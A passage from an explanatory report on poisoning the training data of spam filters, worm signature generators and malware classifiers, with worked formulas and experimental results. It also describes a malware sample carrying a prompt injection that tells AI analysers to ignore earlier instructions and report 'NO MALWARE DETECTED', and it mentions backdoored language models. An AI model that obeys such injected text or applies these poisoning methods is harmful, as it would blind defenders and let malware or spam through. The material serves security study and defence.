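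MITRE is inconsistent about how many samples were broken. It says in its summary that the variants "would not always be executable", but in its list of the attacker's steps it says that most of them won't run. It also doesn't explain how McAfee recognised metame in particular, when any tool that rewrote only the code would leave the strings and compile time unchanged.

### How broken samples could mislead a classifier

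*AI under Attack*, by the Kaspersky researchers Chistyakov and Andreev, distinguishes attacks that put false labels into a training set from attacks that add correctly labelled but strange objects. Its example of false labels is the set of crafted clean files that Microsoft described in 2013. The altered ransomware is closer to the second kind, because every sample did descend from the family the vendors named.

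Suppose a vendor has 200 genuine samples of a ransomware family, 10 of them from the build that the uploader later altered. The uploader then adds 800 variants of that build. They could weaken the vendor's classifier as follows:

1. Scanners recognise the strings or code that survived the rewriting, and label the variants with the family's name.
2. The vendor adds the variants to its training examples. A check for exact duplicates removes none of them, because a single changed instruction gives a file a different hash.
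3. The altered build now accounts for 810 of the family's 1,000 examples, or 81 percent instead of 5. Its strings and compile time have become common signs of the family. The encryption code that all the genuine samples share has become a less reliable sign, because the tool has rewritten parts of it.
4. The learning algorithm therefore gives more weight to the strings and compile time and less to the encryption code.
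5. The criminals release a new build with new text and a new compile time. The classifier misses it, even though the encryption code is the same as before.

A classifier that learns from behaviour could go wrong in another way. If the vendor runs every sample on a test machine and all 800 variants crash, only a fifth of the family's examples will encrypt any files. The classifier might give less weight to encryption, or learn to associate crashing with ransomware and flag harmless programs that crash.

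The variants could also do no harm, or even help. Engineers often add altered copies of training examples so that a model learns to ignore superficial changes. A classifier that has trained on 800 rewritten versions of one program may recognise the next rewritten version more easily. A vendor might also discard files that don't run, or count near-identical files as one example. The samples alone do not show whether a classifier got worse, got better or never trained on them.

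### What a vendor would have to measure

MITRE's only specific evidence of an effect is that several vendors "started to classify" the files as the ransomware family even though most of the files would not run. That could happen without any classifier learning from the files. If a vendor already had a signature for some of the strings in the original program, it would match every variant that kept those strings.

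"Started" may mean that the vendors' verdicts changed after the uploads. Even so, a vendor could have written a new signature or copied another vendor's verdict without retraining a model. The results of each file's first scan would help show whether the uploads had any effect. If a vendor's scanner flagged every variant on its first scan, including the first one uploaded, the uploads did not cause those detections.

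To find out whether the variants harmed a model, a vendor could train it with and without them, keeping everything else the same. It would then test both versions on genuine samples of the family collected later, along with other malware and clean files. It should repeat each training run several times, because many learning algorithms start from random values and give slightly different results. It would also have to check that it had trained the model released to customers on the variants.

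A vendor that watched only its overall detection rate would probably overlook a drop in the affected family, so it would need a separate result for that family. If the family makes up 0.5 percent of the malware in the test, a fall in its detection rate from 95 to 75 percent lowers the overall rate by only 0.1 percentage points.

Neither McAfee nor Christiaan Beek, the researcher who reported the case, appears to have published such a test or any fuller account. MITRE does not name the ransomware family, the vendors or any model, or say how many samples there were. It also gives no hashes. A few hashes would let other researchers find the samples on VirusTotal, check whether they run and compare vendors' verdicts.

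Whether or not they affected any classifier, the uploads increased reports of the ransomware family, which prompted McAfee to investigate. Anyone who used those reports to judge how common the ransomware was would have overestimated the danger, at least until somebody noticed that the samples were nearly identical.

### A test, a criminal or a deliberate attack

According to MITRE, an "Unknown" actor obtained metame, altered a ransomware sample, uploaded the variants and thereby poisoned a dataset. Someone with no interest in training data could have taken the first three steps.

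A researcher or student might have used VirusTotal to find out how many scanners would still recognise ransomware after metame had rewritten it. This would explain why the uploader made so many variants, used a public tool and left the same compile time in every file. It would also explain why the uploader did not care whether the files worked, since a careless experimenter might never have run them. Evidence for this would include a paper or thesis with matching samples, or harmless programs that the same person had altered and uploaded for comparison.

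The uploader may have been a criminal looking for a version that antivirus products missed. But he would have needed that version to run, and uploading his attempts to VirusTotal would have given them to the vendors he wanted to evade. He may have planned to scan the variants first and check later whether they ran, or he may have been inexperienced. A criminal with this aim would probably have uploaded small batches, changed his method according to the results and stopped once few scanners flagged a variant. That variant might then have appeared in a real attack.

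Someone trying to corrupt training data would not have needed working files either, only variants that vendors still recognised and stored under the family's name. But the identical compile time made the files easy to group and discard, and a careful attacker could have changed it without affecting how the program ran. Evidence for deliberate poisoning would include uploads through many accounts, further batches timed to reach vendors before they retrained, and a new build of the ransomware that lacked exactly the features the variants had made common.

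A researcher's test seems the simplest explanation, since it accounts for both the broken files and the lack of disguise, but the available evidence is too limited to rule out the others. VirusTotal may have better evidence in its upload records, such as the accounts, countries and times of the submissions. If one account uploaded everything in an afternoon, that would fit a test, while uploads over several months from unrelated accounts would make sabotage more likely.

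### From "Source: None" to "Realized"

The case entered MITRE's collection soon after the collection began. In October 2020, Microsoft's *Cyberattacks against machine learning systems are more common than you think* announced the Adversarial ML Threat Matrix, the forerunner of ATLAS. Microsoft and MITRE released the matrix with contributions from 11 organisations, to help security analysts detect and respond to attacks on machine learning. Microsoft argued that many businesses had not examined the security of their systems.

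An early draft of the case, MITRE's *Added VirusTotal Case*, credits Beek and ends with "Source: None". According to McAfee, Beek had directed threat intelligence at McAfee Labs and led incident response and forensics at Foundstone, its forensic services arm. His experience makes his report a good reason to believe that the uploads happened and that the samples were related. But the draft also says that the samples poisoned "the ML model(s)" used to classify the family, and it gives no evidence for this.

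In a version dated 3 December 2020, the GitHub user keithmanville (2020) changed the claim about the models to one about their data, writing in *added VirusTotal case-study* that the samples had poisoned the dataset that the models use. This is more cautious, because bad data can enter a dataset without changing how a model performs. But nobody had shown that any vendor trained on the samples, and the wording "model(s)" suggests that the writer did not have a particular model in mind. The new version also left out the line "Source: None". The page said that its case studies had been selected "because of the impact to production ML systems", but this one describes no such impact.

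The current ATLAS entry still includes the claim about the dataset. It credits McAfee's research team without naming Beek, and it lists no references, while the other six of the first seven ATLAS case studies each have at least one. MITRE lists VirusTotal as the target, although VirusTotal only passes on files and other companies' verdicts. Any classifier the samples harmed would have belonged to a vendor or to a researcher who used the data.

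The case also appears to support MITRE's rating of training data poisoning as "Realized". MITRE's *Updates* (2025) introduced three levels of evidence for each attack technique. "Feasible" means that the technique has worked in research, "Demonstrated" that it has worked in an exercise or demonstration on a realistic system, and "Realized" that a threat actor has used it in a real-world incident. MITRE offers the levels as a filter to help users prioritize between emerging and mature threats, so the rating could influence what a company spends money on.

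Few incidents seem to support the rating. PromptRiskDB's *Poison Training Data*, a copy of an earlier ATLAS page, lists only the VirusTotal case and Tay, a Microsoft chatbot that Twitter users taught to post abuse in 2016. If the VirusTotal uploader was a student testing a tool, no threat actor was involved, and Tay would be the only incident on that page that supports the rating.

ATLAS has a separate entry for poisoning a model, which includes training it on poisoned data. MITRE rates that entry only as "Demonstrated". The lower rating fits the VirusTotal evidence better, because McAfee found suspicious data but did not report a change in any model.

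Other catalogues preserve only some of the uncertainty about the case. AVID's *VirusTotal Poisoning* (2023), an entry in a database of AI vulnerabilities, copies MITRE's summary but omits the steps, including the claim about the dataset. It still classifies the case as "Ingest Poisoning" and lists VirusTotal as the affected system, without mentioning that the uploader is unknown. PromptRiskDB's *VirusTotal Poisoning* notes that the actor is unknown but repeats the claim that the samples poisoned the dataset. It also dates the case to 1 January 2020, which in ATLAS stands for the whole year.

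*MITRE ATLAS*, a glossary page by the training company CyberDefenders, describes ATLAS's case studies as "real attacks on real systems, not hypotheticals". MITRE itself labels many of them as exercises, meaning that researchers carried them out to show that an attack was possible. The VirusTotal case appears in several catalogues, but all these versions go back to McAfee's one report so, like copied antivirus verdicts, they add no independent evidence.

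Chistyakov and Andreev don't offer independent support for the ransomware case either. They say that somebody has poisoned VirusTotal's data, but they cite Microsoft's 2013 slides, and their paper came out in 2019, before MITRE published the case.

### A prototype uploaded in 2025

ATLAS also includes a more recent VirusTotal upload that is much better documented. In June 2025 the security company Check Point reported unfinished malware called Skynet, which a user in the Netherlands had uploaded. The program collected files from the computer but printed them on the screen instead of sending them to anyone. It also contained a message telling AI systems that analyse malware to ignore their earlier instructions and answer "NO MALWARE DETECTED". Check Point tried the message on several models, and it didn't work.

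MITRE classifies Skynet as an incident by an unknown threat actor, although the unfinished program, too, could be someone's experiment. But MITRE's entry links to Check Point's report and includes the uploader's country and the fact that the trick failed.

Skynet was an attempt to evade detection, but a message that fooled the AI system could also poison a classifier if a vendor saved the system's answer as the file's label and later trained the classifier on it.

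## Experiments on poisoning a spam filter

In a laboratory, researchers can compare a spam filter trained with an attacker's messages to one trained without them. No outsider could do this for Yahoo Mail, Gmail or the vendors that received the altered ransomware. In 2008, Nelson, Barreno and colleagues made this comparison for SpamBayes, a free filter with over 700,000 downloads, in *Exploiting Machine Learning to Subvert Your Spam Filter*. They found that an attacker who supplied 1 percent of the training messages could make the filter useless.

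SpamBayes is far simpler than the filters that large webmail services use today. It scores a message by counting words, so a person can work out by hand how an attacker's messages change its score.

### How SpamBayes scores a message

SpamBayes splits a message into tokens, which are mainly words but also include pieces of the header, the technical lines above the text. It compares how often each token has appeared in spam and in legitimate mail. Suppose the training set has N_S spam messages and N_H legitimate ones, and the token w appears in N_S(w) of the spam messages and N_H(w) of the legitimate ones. Its raw spam score is

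P(w) = N_H N_S(w) / (N_H N_S(w) + N_S N_H(w)).

A token's score runs from 0, if it has appeared only in legitimate mail, to 1, if it has appeared only in spam. If the training set has equal numbers of spam and legitimate messages, a token found in 30 spam messages and 10 legitimate ones scores 0.75.

One or two messages are weak evidence, so SpamBayes moves the score of a rare token towards a default value x:

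f(w) = (s x + N(w) P(w)) / (s + N(w)).

Here N(w) is the number of training messages that contain the token, and s determines how much the default counts. With x = 0.5 and s = 1, a word that has appeared in a single legitimate message scores 0.25 instead of 0.

To judge a new message, SpamBayes takes up to 150 tokens whose scores are furthest from 0.5, and ignores any between 0.4 and 0.6. It combines them by Fisher's method, a standard way to merge the results of several independent statistical tests. The message score is

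I = (1 + H − S) / 2, where H = 1 − χ²₂ₙ(−2 Σ log f(w)).

The sum covers the n chosen tokens, and χ²₂ₙ is the cumulative distribution function of the chi-square distribution with 2n degrees of freedom. S has the same formula as H, with 1 − f(w) in place of f(w). H is close to 1 when the tokens have high spam scores, and S is close to 1 when they have low ones.

By default, SpamBayes labels a message legitimate if it scores 0.15 or less, "unsure" if it scores above 0.15 and up to 0.9, and spam if it scores above 0.9. Some mail programs put unsure messages in a separate folder, while others leave them in the inbox. Nelson and colleagues considered a legitimate message marked unsure nearly as bad as one marked spam, because the user has to sort it by hand either way.

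### Why rare words move most

Suppose SpamBayes has trained on 5,000 spam and 5,000 legitimate messages. A word that appears in 10 of the spam messages and 200 of the legitimate ones has a raw score of 10/210, or about 0.05. An attacker then sends 101 messages containing the word, and the filter trains on them as spam. The word now appears in 111 of 5,101 spam messages, or 2.2 percent, compared with 4 percent of the legitimate ones. Its raw score rises to 0.35, which is still a mild sign of legitimate mail.

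A rarer word, found in 1 spam message and 20 legitimate ones, also starts at 0.05. After the same attack, it appears in 2 percent of the spam and 0.4 percent of the legitimate mail, and its score rises to 0.83. A common word, found in 100 spam and 2,000 legitimate messages, rises only from 0.05 to 0.09. Each word gains 101 appearances in spam, but these change the common word's score less because it had already appeared in far more messages. Smoothing hardly changes these figures, because even the rarest of the three words had appeared in 21 messages before the attack.

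The number of attack messages therefore matters more than their share of the training set. If the filter had trained on ten times as much mail but the rare word had still appeared in only 1 spam and 20 legitimate messages, the same 101 messages would raise the word's score to 0.84, even though they would make up only about 0.1 percent of the training set. A surname or product name could easily be that rare in a large collection.

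Huang, Joseph and colleagues point out in *Adversarial Machine Learning* (2011) that rare words have a drawback for the attacker, because they are less likely to appear in the messages he wants to block. He can either include a very large number of words or find out which ones the victim's mail will contain. Nelson and colleagues tested both approaches.

### The dictionary attack

A dictionary attack puts a whole dictionary of words in each spam message so that the filter starts blocking legitimate mail. A spammer might want this because a user who keeps losing legitimate messages may switch the filter off.

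Nelson and colleagues took their mail from a public research collection of 52,790 spam and 39,399 legitimate messages. The legitimate mail came largely from employees of Enron, an American energy company. From this collection they sampled inboxes of 10,000 messages, half of them spam, and tested the filter on messages it had not trained on. One version of the attack used the 98,568 words in the dictionary of the spelling checker aspell. Another used the 90,000 most common words from Usenet, an old network of discussion groups. The two lists shared about 61,000 words.

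With 101 attack messages, the Usenet version made SpamBayes misclassify 36 percent of legitimate mail. It did more damage than the spelling dictionary because real messages contain slang and misspellings. Nelson and colleagues also simulated an "optimal" attack that included every possible token, which no real attacker could do. This attack soon made the filter reject all legitimate mail.

Barreno and colleagues later repeated the attacks on smaller inboxes of about 1,000 messages and gave exact losses. The attacker again controlled 1 percent of the training messages, or about ten. Legitimate mail fared as follows:

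| Words in the attack messages | Marked legitimate | Marked unsure | Marked spam |
|---|---|---|---|
| No attack | 97% | 2.5% | 0% |
| aspell dictionary | 66% | 23% | 12% |
| Usenet words | 47% | 29% | 24% |
| Every possible token | 4.6% | 12% | 83% |

After the attack, the filter marked at least 98 percent of spam as spam, up from 80 percent before. The spammer gains only if the user gives up on the filter, but webmail users usually cannot switch off their provider's filter.

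The figure of 1 percent also understates the attack, because the attack messages were far longer than ordinary mail. Nelson and colleagues acknowledge that 204 of the Usenet messages, about 2 percent of the inbox, contained 6.4 times as many tokens as all the original mail together. Each attack message had 90,000 tokens, which implies that an ordinary message had fewer than 300. At 1 percent of the messages, the attacker supplied roughly three quarters of the tokens.

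A later experiment, described in *A Mixture Model Based Defense for Data Poisoning Attacks* (2018), used attack messages of normal length against naive Bayes, a related method that also scores words separately. It started with 15,977 genuine training messages and added attack messages whose words followed the frequencies of legitimate mail. The filter's accuracy began to fall rapidly only after about 20,000 attack messages, when the attacker controlled more than half of the training set. The two filters combine word scores differently, so the comparison is rough. But the much higher number makes sense, since short messages with typical wording consist mostly of common words, whose scores are hard to change.

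The idea of attacking a spam filter with common words predates 2008. Virus Bulletin's *Does Bayesian poisoning exist?* (2006) describes a 2004 technical report from Dalhousie University in which Stern, Mason and Shepherd added common English words to spam used for training and testing. A filter's precision, the share of messages it marks as spam that really are spam, fell from 84 to 67 percent in one test and from 94 to 84 percent in another.

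After the SpamBayes paper appeared, someone signing as "j" on the filter's mailing list compared it to a 2004 Dalhousie report and said they had not seen spammers use such attacks in the four years between the two. j also wondered how big the messages had to be for so few of them to affect training.

### The focused attack

A focused attack tries to block one expected message. Nelson and colleagues imagined a contractor who wants to keep a rival's bid from reaching a customer. The contractor sends the customer spam containing the names of the rival company, its products and its employees. Once the filter has trained on this spam, it is more likely to classify the real bid as spam.

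The attacker doesn't need to know the whole message, but each word he fails to guess makes the attack weaker. Suppose SpamBayes judges a message by ten rare words, each with a score of 0.05. The message score is then almost 0. If the attack raises all ten scores to 0.83, the message scores 0.99 and SpamBayes marks it as spam. If the attacker has guessed only five of the ten words, the message scores about 0.24 and SpamBayes marks it as unsure.

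The first experiments targeted 20 legitimate messages and used an inbox of 5,000 messages. With 300 attack messages and a 30 percent chance of guessing each token, the attack changed the filter's classification of 60 percent of the targets. (The 300 messages are 6 percent of 5,000, though Nelson and colleagues describe them as 16 percent of the inbox.) With 100 attack messages and a 50 percent chance of guessing each token, the attack succeeded against 32 percent of the targets.

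Later tests by the same group found much stronger effects. Barreno's *Evaluating the Security of Machine Learning Algorithms* (2008) reports that when the attacker knew half of the target's tokens, 100 attack messages in a 5,000-message inbox made the filter misclassify the target nearly every time. In the smaller inboxes that Barreno and colleagues tested in 2010, about ten attack messages were enough. When the attacker guessed half of the tokens, SpamBayes marked 71 percent of the targets unsure and 23 percent spam. When the attacker knew all of them, it marked 86 percent spam and the rest unsure.

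Part of the difference may come from the headers. The first version of the focused attack copied a complete header from a random spam message, including the lines that describe the format of the text. Barreno made sure those lines matched the attack message. A mismatch could have prevented SpamBayes from reading some of the attacker's words, though he does not give this as the reason. The 2010 inboxes were also smaller, so SpamBayes had less earlier evidence about each word.

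These results show that the attack can work on SpamBayes, but its success rate depends heavily on the set-up. An attacker who formats his messages correctly would probably succeed more often than the 32 percent reported in the original paper.

An attacker can also target a message whose wording he knows in advance. In *Reverse Bayesian poisoning*, Jonker, Mauw and Schmitz considered Helios, an online voting system that emails voters their invitations. These emails follow templates, so the attacker can copy the right words instead of guessing them. The researchers trained Bogofilter, another free filter with a similar learning method, on Enron mail and spam. By adding attack messages with keywords from the templates, they could easily make the filter suppress genuine Helios emails.

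The researchers assumed the worst case, in which the voter marks every attack message as spam. They also planned to test a Bogofilter setting that trains the filter on its own verdicts. With this setting, an attacker can send many more messages because the voter doesn't have to react to each one. Suppressing the invitations of one group of voters could change an election's result, and a voter who never saw an invitation might not realize that anything was wrong.

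### Attack mail compared with false votes

The SpamBayes attacker needs only the victim's address and a filter that trains on the mail it receives, which is less access than a spammer needs to manipulate votes. He can write any text, but the experiments restricted his control over the headers and assumed that the filter would always learn his messages as spam. Because that label is correct, an honest user who presses "report spam" helps him.

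The false voters at Yahoo and Gmail needed accounts at the provider, but those accounts let them choose the label. Their false "not spam" votes were meant to get spam delivered, whereas the SpamBayes attacks cause false positives. Barreno and colleagues say that adding messages labelled as legitimate would make it easier for an attacker to get spam through, but would do little to help him block legitimate mail. They did not test such labels in these experiments.

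In *Misleading Learners*, Nelson and colleagues (2009) came closer to the spammers' aim with a third attack on SpamBayes, which put spam in the victim's inbox. They describe the attacker as having access to 1 percent of the spam training messages, which would be 0.5 percent of all the messages if half were spam.

The rule about rare words should also apply to false votes on any filter that counts words this way, because the formula treats spam and legitimate mail symmetrically. Suppose the name of a new pill has appeared in 20 spam messages and 1 legitimate one among the original 10,000, giving it a score of 0.95. If a spammer gets 101 copies of his advertisement labelled as legitimate, the score falls to 0.17. He doesn't need a dictionary because he knows what his next message will say.

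The 1 percent figure does not apply to webmail providers, because it came from experiments with very large messages, small inboxes and a filter that gave every training message equal weight. A webmail provider can discount votes from suspicious accounts and also uses evidence that the message text cannot change, such as the sender's reputation. Barreno expected the attacks to have little overall effect on SpamAssassin, which combines a similar word-scoring component with other checks.

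The focused attack is a more realistic threat to a filter that serves one person or a small organization than to a large provider's filter. A few dozen messages can be a noticeable share of one person's mail, but not of the mail a large provider receives.

False votes may also be harder to spot than attack messages, such as the conspicuous emails used in a dictionary attack, because a spammer can vote on ordinary-looking advertisements. *A Comprehensive Analysis of Adversarial Attacks against Spam Filters* (2025) cites similar research on label flipping, an attack that gives training examples the wrong labels. Some defences struggle to detect it because the poisoned examples closely resemble real data.

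Barreno and colleagues wrote in 2010 that spammers' known attacks on deployed filters were mostly evasion, and Huang and colleagues repeated this a year later. Spammers had already cast false votes at Yahoo in 2009, but the study describing them did not appear until 2011. Spammers were therefore trying to corrupt filters' training data, using false votes rather than dictionary attacks, while researchers still regarded such attacks as mainly a laboratory subject.

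### Later filters and language models

Researchers have since poisoned other kinds of spam classifier. Some of their experiments let the attacker control labels, as false votes do, but most also give the attacker more access than a webmail user has.

*Application of BadNets in Spam Filters* (2023) describes a backdoor attack, which trains a classifier to react to a hidden trigger. The experimenters added a trigger to 10 percent of the spam in the training set and relabelled those messages as legitimate. They did not change the legitimate training mail. They then tested the filter on spam and legitimate messages that all contained the trigger. If such an attack works, the filter can still catch ordinary spam, so the usual accuracy tests may not detect the backdoor.

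A spammer could try the same thing by putting an unusual phrase in every message he votes "not spam", then using the phrase in a later campaign. But to match the experiment, he would have to get one in ten of the provider's spam training messages relabelled, which would take more than controlling most of the votes on a single campaign.

*Poisoning Bayesian Inference via Data Deletion and Replication* (2025) studies an attacker who can delete and duplicate training examples. The target was a classifier trained on 979 text messages from a collection that was half spam. To make one word look like a sign of a legitimate message, the attack deleted 8 of the 161 spam messages containing it. For another word, it deleted 7 of 39. A user can send the same message repeatedly but cannot delete other people's spam from a provider's training set, so this attack requires an insider or a break-in.

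*A Convex-Analytic Reformulation for Poisoning Attacks on Logistic Regression* (2026) tests attacks on logistic regression, a type of linear classifier, using eight datasets. One is Spambase, which uses an old and simple model of email and contains 4,601 messages. The attacker could add between 5 and 20 percent of the training data, and each poisoned example was a list of numbers between 0 and 1. An attacker on a real mail service would also have to write a message that produced those numbers, which may be impossible for some combinations.

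Research on neural spam filters has often dealt with evasion. *An Investigation of Large Language Models and Their Vulnerabilities in Spam Detection* (2025) tested filters built on GPT-2 and BERT, two early language models. The experimenters inserted "magic words" or whole sentences into spam from the Enron collection and another dataset. In some tests the filters then flagged no spam. The insertions generally worked better near the start of a message than at the end.

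The insertions show that a neural filter can depend heavily on a few words, even though it doesn't score each word separately as SpamBayes does. They did not poison anything, but an attacker who could influence the training labels might try to make the filter depend on more words in the same way.

A huge training set may not protect a large language model from poisoning. *On The Dangers of Poisoned LLMs In Security Automation* (2025), which describes a model poisoned to misclassify security alerts, cites evidence that an attack needs a nearly constant number of documents, regardless of the size of the model or its clean training data. This resembles the rare-word result for SpamBayes, although the two systems learn very differently. If it also held for a language model that filters mail, a provider could not assume it was safe just because an attacker controlled a tiny fraction of its training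 data. The attacker would still have to get the provider to select his messages for training.

A realistic test of vote gaming would need honest users who sometimes vote against the attacker, a junk folder that few of them open, a way of weighting accounts, and regular retraining of the filter. Researchers could measure how many extra spam messages reached inboxes for each false vote, and for how long. A large provider could run the test on its own stored votes, with and without those it attributes to spammers.

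## Experiments on poisoning malware detectors

Researchers were misleading worm detectors with planted network traffic before anyone reported finding crafted files at an antivirus company. Worms, which are programs that copy themselves from computer to computer, can spread faster than people can write signatures against them. Several groups therefore built signature generators that watched a network, picked out suspicious traffic and wrote blocking rules automatically. Two papers in the conference volume *Recent Advances in Intrusion Detection* (2006) described how an outsider could exploit such systems, one with an attack that makes a generator block ordinary traffic and the other with an attack that helps a worm escape detection even when every training sample is correctly labeled.

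### Making a filter block a web page

Chung and Mok (2006), in *Allergy Attack Against Automatic Signature Generation*, attacked Autograph, the experimental system that generated signatures to match worm traffic. An allergy attack causes a defence to block something harmless. The attacker's traffic has to look suspicious enough for the generator to use and contain whatever he wants blocked. Against Autograph, the attacker's machines scanned the network to look infected, then sent the same request a browser would send for a chosen web page. Autograph cut this traffic into blocks of bytes and turned the most common blocks into signatures, which matched every later request for the page.

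To guard against such mistakes, Autograph recorded blocks from normal traffic during a training period and never used them as signatures. Chung and Mok bypassed this safeguard by sending random fragments of the request. A fragment that starts in the middle of a known block can produce a new block that overlaps two known ones. The new block is not among the recorded blocks, but it still occurs in every genuine request for the page.

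The experimenters tried this on requests for three web pages at the University of Texas. In each round, two machines each sent 30 fragments 50 times. They had already put every block from the three requests, and from five related ones, on the list of harmless blocks. When the fragments were at least as long as Autograph's minimum block, at least 80% of rounds still produced a signature. Many of the signatures blocked all requests from the Internet Explorer browser, which is broader than an attacker might want.

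The experiment was easier than a real attack in one respect, because Chung and Mok fed Autograph recordings of their own traffic and no other suspicious traffic competed with it. They expected that in a real attack, about 20 machines, each sending more copies, would overcome that competition.

A stricter safeguard would test each new signature against a large store of normal traffic. Chung and Mok (2007), in *Advanced Allergy Attacks*, described two ways around it. The first uses signatures that match only future requests, so they cause no false positives when the system tests them. An attacker can predict parts of next week's requests because news sites put the date in their page addresses and Microsoft numbered its security bulletins. The second uses many signatures, each of which blocks too little traffic to fail the test. Based on experiments with two newer signature generators, Polygraph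 and Hamsa, they estimated that these attacks would block between 10 and 100 percent of requests to CNN, Amazon and Google.

### The same weaknesses in antivirus automation

Chung and Mok blamed what they called semantic-free signature generation. Such a generator ignores what the bytes do in an attack, so it gives a sequence that lets a worm take over a server no more weight than one that every browser sends. The attack is also easier if a system uses one property to find suspicious traffic and another to write the signature. Autograph, for example, flagged machines that scanned the network, but its signatures matched the content of their messages.

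Microsoft's antivirus had both weaknesses in 2013. Borrowed pattern fragments made the crafted files look suspicious, but the signature came partly from the genuine program around those fragments. The 2012 incident that Kaspersky Lab reported resembles the attack on future traffic, because the doctored copies did no harm until the programs' makers released new versions. Whoever made the copies may not have planned that delay.

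One system that Chung and Mok analysed on paper comes even closer to antivirus software. It looked for similar program code in messages between many computers and blocked any message containing code with the same structure, without checking whether the code belonged to a worm. An attacker could therefore send around pieces of a legitimate program until the filter stopped people from downloading it. Chung and Mok suggested security patches and worm removal tools as possible targets.

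Identifying real attacks without error would make this harder but not impossible. FLIPS, another system in their survey, watched a web server closely enough to recognise injected attack code reliably. It then searched recent suspicious requests for the one most similar to that code, and used it as the signature. It measured the similarity of two strings as

2C / (S₁ + S₂),

where C is the length of their longest shared sequence and S₁ and S₂ are their lengths. In Chung and Mok's example, the attacker wants to block a request of 475 bytes. He sends the request with 100 bytes of gibberish at the end, which makes it look suspicious. At the same time he sends a real attack that carries a copy of this longer request. FLIPS recognises the attack, finds that the longer request has a similarity of 0.73 to the captured code, and makes it the signature. The genuine request then has a similarity of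 2 × 475 / (475 + 575), or 0.90, to the signature, so FLIPS blocks it.

These papers appeared years before the known antivirus incidents, but nothing suggests that the people behind the incidents had read them. The 2013 attacker also had an advantage that the experiments lacked, because antivirus vendors relied partly on one another's verdicts, whereas Autograph classified traffic on its own.

### Misleading a learner with correct labels

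In *Paragraph*, the second 2006 paper, Newsome, Karp and Song attacked Polygraph, a signature generator they had designed for worms that change most of their bytes with each copy. One of Polygraph's methods looked for byte strings that appeared in every captured copy and produced a signature that required all of them.

A worm's author can defeat this method with red herrings, which are strings that the worm does not need. If he puts 400 of them in every copy, Polygraph's signature requires all 400 as well as the strings the worm needs. He then drops one red herring, and new copies evade detection until Polygraph captures one and corrects the signature. He can repeat this with another red herring each time until none of the 400 are left.

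A simpler version does not require him to know when the signature changes. Each copy of the worm includes each of α unnecessary strings with probability p. After Polygraph has captured s copies, about αpˢ of the strings will have appeared in all of them by chance and become part of the signature. A new copy contains all of these with probability p raised to the power αpˢ, so the expected share of copies that escape is

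F(s) = 1 − p^(αpˢ).

With 400 strings and p = 0.995, the signature misses about 85 percent of new copies after Polygraph has captured 10 copies, and 52 percent after it has captured 200. The miss rate falls to 1 percent only after about 1,000 captures.

Adding the strings is almost no burden for the worm's author. Newsome and colleagues tested the random version with a real web server attack that already needed 800 bytes of padding, and hid 400 two-byte strings in that padding. They also simulated an outbreak among a million vulnerable machines, with Polygraph monitoring 1,000 addresses and distributing every new signature instantly. A worm without red herrings infected 4,990 machines before a correct signature stopped it. Dropping the strings one at a time raised the number to 330,000, and the random version reached 305,000.

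Unlike the crafted files at Microsoft, these worms were malicious, and Polygraph labelled them correctly. The altered ransomware on VirusTotal could have worked similarly, with its shared text and compile time as the red herrings.

Polygraph's other method scored each string separately, much as SpamBayes scores words. It divided each string's frequency in worms by its frequency in harmless traffic, then multiplied the results for all the strings in a message. Red herrings did not defeat it, because it could still catch a worm that lacked some of them. Newsome and colleagues found another attack on it, which uses strings that occur together in a particular kind of harmless message.

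Suppose ten strings appear together in 5 percent of harmless messages, and each copy of the worm contains three of the ten, chosen at random. Each string then occurs in 30 percent of worm copies, so it multiplies a message's score by 0.3/0.05, or 6. Suppose also that the strings the worm needs to function multiply the score by 10,000 in total. A worm copy scores 6³ × 10,000, or about 2.2 million, while a harmless message with all ten strings scores 6¹⁰, or about 60 million. Any threshold low enough to catch the worm also blocks those harmless messages. Collecting more copies of the worm does not solve the problem.

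Barreno and colleagues classify this as an availability attack. But to avoid blocking the harmless messages, an operator would have to raise the threshold and let the worm through, so the attacker gains either way.

### A backdoor made of harmless files

Fourteen years later, Severi, Meyer and colleagues (2020) tested a similar idea on trained malware classifiers in *Explanation-Guided Backdoor Poisoning Attacks Against Malware Classifiers*, using harmless files to plant a backdoor. Their attacker adds a chosen pattern of features to many harmless programs and uploads them to a scanning service, where antivirus engines correctly judge them harmless. A vendor then trains its classifier on these programs, and the classifier learns to treat the pattern as a sign of harmless software. The attacker then puts the same pattern in his malware.

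He needs to find a pattern that the classifier will rely on. Severi and colleagues used SHAP, a method that estimates how much each feature of a file contributed to a classifier's decision. A positive SHAP value means that the feature pushed the decision towards malware, and a negative value that it pushed towards harmless. They built patterns in two ways:

- In the independent method, the attacker picks the features with the most influence in either direction, then gives each a value that is rare or that says little about whether a file is malicious. With little evidence against it, his own files can determine what the classifier learns.
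- In the combined method, he picks the feature that points most strongly to harmless software, together with a common value for it. He then sets aside all files without that value and repeats the search among the rest. The finished pattern already occurs in real harmless programs, which makes his files harder to pick out.

Most experiments used EMBER, a public collection that describes each of 1.1 million Windows programs by 2,351 features. The training set contained 600,000 labelled programs, half of them malicious. Severi and colleagues attacked two classifiers: LightGBM, which combines many decision trees, and EmberNN, a small neural network. They also tested a classifier for PDF documents on 10,000 files, and one for Android apps on 5,560 malicious and 123,453 harmless apps.

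The table gives some of the strongest results. The last column covers only malware that the classifier recognised before the attack, so every value in it would be 100 percent without poisoning.

| Classifier | Features in the pattern | Poisoned share of training set | Marked malware still detected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Windows, LightGBM | 8 | 1% | under 3% |
| Windows, EmberNN | 128 | 1% | 0.75% |
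| PDF, random forest | 30 | 1.5% | 21% |
| Android, linear classifier | 30 | 2% | 43% |

For the Windows classifiers, 1 percent was 6,000 programs. With only 1,500, the most effective pattern still made LightGBM miss more than half of the marked malware. The classifier's accuracy on ordinary files fell by less than 0.1 percent on average.

A typical backdoor in a malware detector lets through any malware that carries the trigger pattern, including other people's. *Jigsaw Puzzle* (2022) proposes a selective backdoor for Android malware that protects only the attacker's own programs. A vendor that tests for backdoors by adding a suspected pattern to assorted malware would be less likely to find this kind.

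Severi and colleagues trace the poisoning of malware analysis further back, to a 2014 attack by Biggio and colleagues on Malheur, a tool that groups malware by behaviour. Such a tool uses no labels, so an attacker doesn't need to influence any vendor's verdict. The attacker could instead try to make the tool merge two families by submitting programs whose behaviour lies between them. If analysts then wrote one signature for the merged group, it might fit neither family well.

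### What an attacker can change in a real program

The first two rows of the table assume that the attacker can give any feature any value found in harmless files. He has much less freedom when he has to edit a real program. Most of EMBER's features are hashed, meaning that a formula condenses many details of the file into a few numbers, so he cannot easily work out which edit would produce a given number. That left Severi and colleagues with 35 features to edit directly. Some of these depended on each other; for example, adding a writable section to a program also increases its total number of sections. They ended up with 17 features that their editing tool could set in ordinary Windows programs.

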